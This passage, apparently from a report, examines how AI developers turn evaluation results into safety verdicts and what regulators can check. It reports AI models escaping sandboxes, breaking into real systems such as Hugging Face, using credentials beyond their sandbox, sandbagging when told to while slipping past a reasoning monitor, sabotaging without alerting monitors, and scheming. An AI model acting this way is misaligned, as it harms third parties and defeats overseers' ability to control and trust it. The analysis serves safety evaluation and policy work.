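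A search of past records can also miss incidents if it leaves some records out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The search found three. Claude had been told that the tests were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

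Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million. But the first stage of that search, which mainly looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, and a model without access could not have broken into any outside system. Including transcripts in which a failure was impossible lowers the measured rate without making the model safer. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, where Mythos 5 had internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, the model went out of bounds in about a fifth of the runs.

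### A 3.1% rate and a "low" risk

Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), had a much higher failure rate in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. A small test could distinguish 39% from 3.1%, but distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% would take roughly 60,000 scenarios per model. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

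The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. The 3.1% is the rate of a particular kind of rule-breaking when the model has an easy opportunity. The rating is a judgment about catastrophic harm in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August for earlier models, sets out the kind of argument that connects them. Its main claims include these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
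2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
4. If known misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it.

The sandbox result bears mainly on the second claim. Taking a stray password is misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about, and it is far from a catastrophe. To cause one, a model would have to do much more damage without anyone stopping it, which the first and fourth claims make less likely. The weakened sandbox also provides less protection than a stronger one would.

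The low rating therefore depends more on the other claims than on the 3.1%. The evidence for the first of those claims is less reassuring than it was, given how well Mythos 5.1 completed covert tasks. The *Risk Report* lists two limitations: models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it believes. In cheema's account of Anthropic's audits, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped the model's choices rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. If that awareness makes the model more careful, its rate outside tests could be above 3.1%.

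The sandbox rate also seems to have little effect on the rating. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, when Mythos 5 was one of the main models under review, and cited its greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. Mythos 5.2 broke out of bounds about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5 in the sandbox test, but its rating is still "low". That may be reasonable, because the incidents exposed failures that Anthropic's tests had not predicted, and a better score on one test does not remove that uncertainty. But these results do not show what sandbox rate would have changed the rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but describes Anthropic's risk assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

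## How do capability tests become verdicts of acceptable risk?

Developers test what a model is able to do as well as how it behaves. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it matters much less whether someone can get it to try. Developers usually run these capability tests with the safeguards off, and a low score is reassuring.

A developer has to take two steps to conclude from a low score that a risk is acceptable. The first goes from "the model scored 40% on a virology test" to "the model cannot help someone make a dangerous virus", and the second goes from there to "the risk is acceptable". The first step assumes that a model too weak for the test would also be too weak for the real task. It also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, since an attacker may spend months doing the same. The second step needs a risk tolerance, or at least a decision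 threshold fixed before the test, because without either the developer can call almost any score reassuring.

### Ruling out and failing to find

A dangerous model can score low on a capability test if evaluators fail to elicit its abilities, so a low score does not necessarily rule out danger. Suppose evaluators start with a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model would certainly score below the threshold. If elicitation is strong enough that a dangerous model would score below the threshold only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the chance of danger to about 9%. If elicitation is so weak that a dangerous model would score that low 60% of the time, the same result reduces the chance only to about 38%.

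Elicitation can greatly change a model's test scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman's June 2025 critique for AI Lab Watch, describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did badly until other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. On one set of tests, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but Meta had no good grounds for saying so from its own tests. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

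A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was instructed to underperform, the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to.

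The best tests for ruling out a danger measure an ability the harm requires. For example, a model that cannot troubleshoot basic laboratory work cannot guide a novice through making a virus. Passing such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous, because it may still lack other skills it would need. Anthropic calls its test of RNA design "necessary but insufficient" for this reason. Once models begin to pass, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of inability and has to find a harder test or a different argument.

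### What has changed since 2025

AI Lab Watch mainly complained that companies published results without explaining why the results showed safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning models were nearing the top score. OpenAI still put o3 below its High threshold without explaining why. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and then cleared the model of dangerous weapons capabilities. For one group of hacking tests, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model on three simulated networks. The older model had already passed two of the three.

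Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. OpenAI now does much of this for biology. For Astra, OpenAI compared each score on its tests for the High level with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
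| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are over the threshold, so OpenAI treats Astra as High. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment moves Astra from below the threshold to above it, raising its score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54. The adjustment counts refusals as correct, which is the right choice for a test meant to rule out an ability, because a model that declines to answer may well know the answer.

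OpenAI's case that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology is weaker. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, which use harmless stand-ins for designing a new pathogen. On one of them, predicting which altered viral shells will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls such thresholds preliminary and admits they are hard to set. It doesn't explain what a model scoring 0.600 could do that one scoring 0.528 could not. It also warns that its capability results are a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more. A score just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that Astra's actual ability is below it.

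Anthropic has also become more open about its reasoning. It explains which evidence was decisive in its main verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.1, but it is less clear about what evidence would have reversed them. xAI's verdict on Grok 4.20's hacking ability resembles those in the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised.

### Grok 4.20 and the frontier

xAI tested Grok 4.20 on CyBench, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to break into practice systems. The model succeeded at a rate of 0.53, compared with 0.43 for Grok 4. In April 2026 xAI concluded that because Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier", it did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk.

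In this argument, xAI compares Grok with other companies' models when it should state how much risk is tolerable. It does not claim that Grok lacks a dangerous ability. The best of the other companies' models were already a concern. OpenAI had been treating some of its own models as High in cybersecurity since February, so a model could be behind the frontier and still have abilities that another company thought needed special safeguards. Readers also cannot check the comparison from xAI's card, because the only other CyBench score in it is Grok 4's.

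The comparison is reasonable when an attacker can already use a better model that will do what they want, because a weaker one then adds little. But if a rival's safeguards block an attack and Grok's do not, Grok is the more useful tool even though it is less capable. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the openly malicious tasks in AgentHarm. xAI describes input filters for chemical and biological knowledge but none for hacking.

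Five months after xAI's verdict, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. By xAI's reasoning, a new Grok almost as good at hacking as Astra would not substantially increase the risk. To establish whether the risk is acceptable, xAI would have to name a level of hacking ability at which it would not release a model without stated safeguards, then show, with strong elicitation, that its model falls below that level.

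xAI's verdict on manipulation has a better structure. In that test, Grok had to trick another AI model into saying a codeword, and it won only 8% of the games. xAI reasons that the test is simple, so a model that does badly on it probably lacks advanced powers of persuasion. That is an argument for ruling something out. It would be more convincing if the older Grok 4 had not won 13%, which raises the possibility that the newer model was not trying as hard.

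### An inconclusive influence campaign

Anthropic has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the second tier if it can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

To test for this, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. The model ran campaigns lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms, which banned accounts and limited posting as real ones do. In one scenario it tried to depress turnout for a political candidate, and in the other to inflame social divisions. Its median scores over eight runs at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Both scores were within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier, but the company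 classified the result as inconclusive.

Anthropic's two reasons are that the test seems to be saturated and that the campaign targeted users simulated by Claude. The second reason is good, because simulated users may be easier or harder to manipulate than people, and the tier is partly about lasting effects on people. Saturation is a poor reason for comfort, because a model near the top score might be far more capable than the test can measure.

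Anthropic drew a firmer conclusion from Claude Opus 5's lower scores, reporting at release that the helpful-only version was "well below" the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. The later card gives Opus 5 scores of 23.5 and 26.0, so in the second scenario only 2.5 points separate "well below" from "within the range". The two verdicts are consistent if the test measures a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for the second tier. In that case, no score on this test could have put a model in the second tier, so the range was not really a decision threshold.

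A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still has to decide how to treat it. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model has crossed its lower biological threshold, and treats it as having done so. On manipulation, Anthropic says the model has not conclusively crossed the threshold, and that the company is strengthening safeguards while it builds a more realistic test. The fully trained model refused both scenarios, which makes the doubt less urgent. A trial with consenting human participants could settle much of it, if Anthropic measured whether changed beliefs lasted and decided beforehand how large an effect would count.

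### Mythos 5.1 and the scarce expert

Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

The automated tests did not support that verdict. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences and predicting how they would perform. It also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability at predicting which altered viral shells would assemble. Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, so passing them did not settle the question, and people decided it using their own judgment.

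Experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the rare insight of a world-leading expert. None gave it a 4, and the median among the biologists was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. They found that it seldom produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design. It also made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch, such as giving doses that were guesses. These weaknesses matter for the threshold because the model can't replace an expert if a team needs one to check its work.

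By contrast, in another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

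Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if specialists had no advantage, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. A more decisive trial would have many more teams, including world-leading specialists and some teams without the model. It would also set in advance how close the generalists must come to the specialists before Anthropic would say that the model had replaced the specialist.

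Anthropic is uncertain partly because its tests may not have elicited the model's full ability. The experts used an early helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model too, and reports that the lack of ideas persisted even with sustained effort at better prompting. This is stronger evidence for the verdict than a failure to find the ability would be alone, but Anthropic has not ruled the ability out. It gave the public version of the model, Fable 5.1, stricter biological safeguards than the lower threshold had required for weaker models, so less depends on the verdict being right.

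### DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind set out its reasoning about one danger more explicitly than developers usually do, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerned the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

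1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on tests of both.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, compared each claim with its evidence. They found moderate support for a narrow version of the second premise, that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the version the argument depends on, that the model would lack these abilities in actual use. The awareness tests were limited in scope, and the stealth tests overlapped. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and it was unclear what tools and memory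 the model would have in use.

The first premise had even less support. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy and offer two counterexamples in which the damage took no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

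Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's exceeds it. Both incidents show that a single change can cause losses this large if it goes through a privileged channel. A scheming model with that kind of access might have to escape notice only once, which is much easier than staying hidden over a long period. However, both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have got the same changes approved.

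The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The gaps matter less if it was a research exercise. The reviewers also praised its clarity and its disclosure of some weaknesses, which made their criticism possible.

### When the model has the ability

In cybersecurity, it is getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking partly because of what it had not found, saying it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The model had turned flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser's code into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, although some of the browser's usual defences were missing. Anthropic says the model is getting closer to the upper tier, and it added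 safeguards to the public version.

OpenAI placed the burden of proof on showing that a Critical capability was absent. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

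By then, OpenAI had evidence that Astra had the ability. Its experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some security features, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

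Showing that a model can do something takes far less testing than showing that it cannot, since one working attack on a browser proves that the model can attack that browser. Rating Astra still required some judgment, because one way to meet the Critical threshold is to develop attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts describe two. Irregular, an outside testing firm, saw Astra break into real browsers, phones and databases but not into any fully hardened target. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter rating.

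With that rating, OpenAI gave up the argument that Astra is too weak to cause severe harm by hacking. It now has to show that its safeguards stop attackers from using this ability and stop Astra from using it without permission. A thief who copied the model would get the ability without the filters and monitors around it, so the safety argument also depends on security against theft. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of the model and has tightened access to them.

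Failing to find a jailbreak also doesn't rule out that one exists. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. This aim is more modest and easier to test than a claim that no jailbreak exists, but OpenAI has not published how much time and effort would be enough.

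The evidence about Astra acting on its own is mixed. When OpenAI ordered it to attack a decoy, a monitor that could see all its actions caught every successful attack. In other tests, Astra sometimes carried out sabotage on instruction without alerting the monitors. The monitor OpenAI uses for customers runs alongside the model and does not approve each action first, so harm can happen before it intervenes.

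One advantage of relying on safeguards rather than on a model's inability is that a developer can repair a safeguard after it fails. If a developer releases a model without safeguards because it seemed incapable, and that verdict is wrong, there is no other protection against attackers. OpenAI still bases its verdict that Astra is below Critical in biology on inability, but Astra also has the safeguards OpenAI requires at the High level, which would give some protection if the verdict were wrong.

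## What do readers and regulators conclude from the results?

Most people who rely on a system card will see only a small part of it, perhaps a zero in a table or a statement that the model stayed below a threshold. Regulators can ask for more, though in the United States they mostly get what the developer chose to write. Either group can draw a stronger conclusion than the tests support, even if every number in the card is accurate.

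### Three mistaken inferences

Someone who reads "no failures in 1,000 requests" may conclude that the chat assistant will never fail. The result is compatible with up to about 3,000 dangerous answers a year, but the reader would need to know the rule of three and how many dangerous requests the assistant receives to work that out. The developer may not mention the rule or publish the number of requests.

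Another mistake is to treat a model as safe because it falls below a capability threshold, since the threshold may be too high or the elicitation too weak. A label also doesn't show how close the result was to the threshold. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI rated "Medium" for persuasion. The model's written arguments only "marginally" crossed from low to medium, and its spoken ones stayed low. Samadi expects people to repeat the category more readily than the qualification.

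Labels can also make a model look more dangerous than the evidence shows. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as High in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it reached that threshold. A reader who took "High" as a measurement would think OpenAI had stronger evidence than it did.

The last mistake is to read a benchmark rate as the rate in ordinary use. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful test requests without its claude.ai instructions. If one real conversation in 10,000 contained such a request, the failure rate across all conversations would be about five in a million, not one in 19. The same mistake can make a model look too safe if real attackers are more persistent than the testers. Samadi adds that if a card emphasises results with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it.

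### What experiments have measured

Research on other kinds of risk suggests that people place extra value on reducing a risk to zero. In a study published in 1987, the economists Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber asked shoppers how much extra they would pay for safer household chemicals. The shoppers offered more to cut a risk of injury from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to cut it from 10 in 10,000 to 5, although both changes prevent the same number of injuries. A zero in a system card is only a test result, unlike the actual zero risk in the survey, so readers who treat it as certainty overvalue it.

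Printing a confidence interval beside a result of zero failures may help readers less than hoped. In 2014 the psychologist Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 first-year students six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. The researchers endorsed more than three on average, about as many as the students, who had not yet studied statistical inference.

Journalists tend to repeat the claims they receive. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what an animal study meant for people, 86% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. This is a correlation, so journalists might have exaggerated some of those studies anyway. The finding is still relevant to AI evaluations, because generalizing from mice to patients is a lot like generalizing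 from a benchmark to a million users.

None of these three studies used an AI system card, so they make the mistaken inferences plausible but don't measure how often a card's readers make them. Regulators may do better than shoppers because they can hire statisticians and ask questions. Researchers could test officials directly and cheaply by showing some of them "no failures in 1,000 requests" and others "under 0.3%, with 95% confidence", then asking both groups how many failures to expect in a million requests.

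### Would a deceptive model's card look different?

In 2025 one reader of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 asked whether the company would have seen anything different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. If not, the results are no evidence against deception, however many tests the company ran. The reader also suspected that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes most of their tests, in which case a pass would show little more than that the model suits those tests.

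People who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not meant it as proof of safety. They considered the model safe to release mainly because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they doubted it could fake good behaviour throughout training without leaving signs. They denied having trained it repeatedly against a fixed set of deception tests. They had also examined earlier versions of the model, and expected that a deceptive model would have revealed its deception at some point.

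The point about earlier versions has some merit. Suppose the testers examined 20 of them and had an independent one in ten chance of detecting deception in each. A deceptive model would then reach release undetected only about 12% of the time. But successive versions share most of their training, so whatever hid the deception in one would probably hide it in the next, and the true figure could be much higher. The argument from inability has weakened since 2025 because Anthropic's newer models are better at completing covert tasks.

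### What California can check

California's SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires such a company to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds it has chosen for identifying dangerous capabilities, and to comply with that framework.

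With each new model, the company publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include these summaries in a system card. The statute does not require the number of trials, an upper bound or an accepted probability of harm. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

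State officials receive a little more information than the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which the public has no right to see. A company must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most such incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody would not obviously qualify.

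Whether an official could detect a breach depends on how the company worded its promise. An official could check a numerical limit like xAI's old ones by asking for the results. If the framework promised only "acceptable" risks, the official would have to show that the company had departed from its own judgment. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

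SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. That exception could protect some mistaken inferences from test results. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a developer might sincerely write that testing had confirmed its model could not help anyone build a weapon. The Attorney General would probably have to argue that no reasonable developer would conclude this from such a test.

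### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European code is stricter about form. For each of the main severe risks, a company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based at least on what a model can do. It must also leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. The company still chooses the acceptable level of risk and the size of the margin, but it must justify both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

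The AI Office also receives more evidence than California does. The company sends it a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and when that argument would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can request more. Five samples help an official understand what a test was like, but they are little help in detecting rare failures, because five samples without a failure still leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

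Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It scheduled these fines to begin in August 2026. An official who tests a model need not rely on the company's count and could find that the model had reached a tier its developer said it had not. The official might still not know how likely the model was to cause harm, because the tiers mostly describe what a model is able to do.

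New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), so the developer again sets its own thresholds. Companies will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, which might eventually require more detail about tests.

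Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the law that included annual independent audits and gave officials access to unredacted safety protocols. Wiley Rein's summary of the final law lists neither. An auditor could have detected breaches by comparing a company's policy with its practice, without waiting for an incident. The state is preparing to enforce the final version. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, and the new office has opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

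| Law | Who chooses the tolerance | What officials can compare with the promise | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer | Published summaries, confidential summaries on internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer, using measurable tiers and a safety margin | Model report, samples from evaluations, the Commission's own tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
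| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Why a vague promise is safer to make

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to avoid putting numbers in it, even if the company is honest and its model is good. Suppose it promises that the model will answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions, and the true rate is 4%. In a test of 100 questions, the model would score 5% or higher by chance 37% of the time, a risk that a competitor would avoid by promising "robust" refusals instead.

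The company could cut the chance of a false breach to about 7% by expanding the test to 1,000 questions. Extra questions therefore help a company with a numerical limit, but not one with a zero-failure rule.

Companies also have reasons to be precise. A company can prove that it has met a numerical limit, but it may have to argue with critics about what a vague policy meant. Large customers may want a figure they can write into a contract. The European code requires measurable tiers, so a company that signs it will find it harder to stay entirely vague. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule would cover a change like xAI's removal of its two limits, if the change counts as material. A change of wording alone does not show why the company made it.

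### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex little more than a month after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore the law. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Midas claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

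OpenAI denied any violation. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

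Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. Midas argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks of autonomous task completion. Midas also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI had explained its reading in the card it published with the model.

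OpenAI may well have meant the rule that way all along, but it applied two different burdens of proof in the same release. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, and as lacking long-range autonomy because proxy tests had not shown otherwise. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the rule would probably have required the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

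The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding seems to have settled the question. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than that companies adopt a plan of their choice, describe it honestly and follow it. Judging by the dispute, even this can be hard to enforce when the plan can be read in more than one way and the company measures compliance with a proxy.

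### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin and Johnston soon told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The threshold describes an ability but sets no score, so outsiders could only argue from what the agents had done.

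On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the state says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

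The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if that count is accurate, calculating a failure rate would require the number of test runs and a definition of losing control.

OpenAI disputes that it was careless. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Boone (2026) also reports, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to.

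The two sides also disagree about that cooperation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even a regulator with subpoena power had trouble finding out how often the tests had gone wrong.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. Under the older laws, the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. The older laws also let the state challenge general assurances about safety, beyond what a framework contains,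 so a company does not escape liability simply by avoiding numbers.

The case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight were misleading, even though OpenAI never published an escape rate it would have considered acceptable.

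## What should a safety report state?

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine gave the correlation between trials, which readers need in order to correct for near-duplicate prompts.

Safety targets and tests differ in five ways: size, unit, proxy, conditions and decision rule. Several groups have proposed rules for what developers should publish. Better reporting can show readers how wide these gaps are, but it doesn't close them, and each proposal shows some gaps more clearly than others.

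### Tests of weapons knowledge

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their standard helps most with the proxy and the decision rule. A developer who follows it states the kind of attacker and the ability that a test concerns, includes a sample question, and gives the scores that would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. The developer also discloses whether it chose those scores before running the test, and what results would have changed its conclusion.

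In one example, an imaginary developer knows that science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers in advance that a score below that would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. It would treat a higher score only as a reason for more testing, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

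McCaslin and colleagues assess only how well a developer reports a test, so an honest report of a bad test could earn full marks. They warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the report at least partly met. Google DeepMind's report met 5 of 19 on its best test, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23 on its best. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

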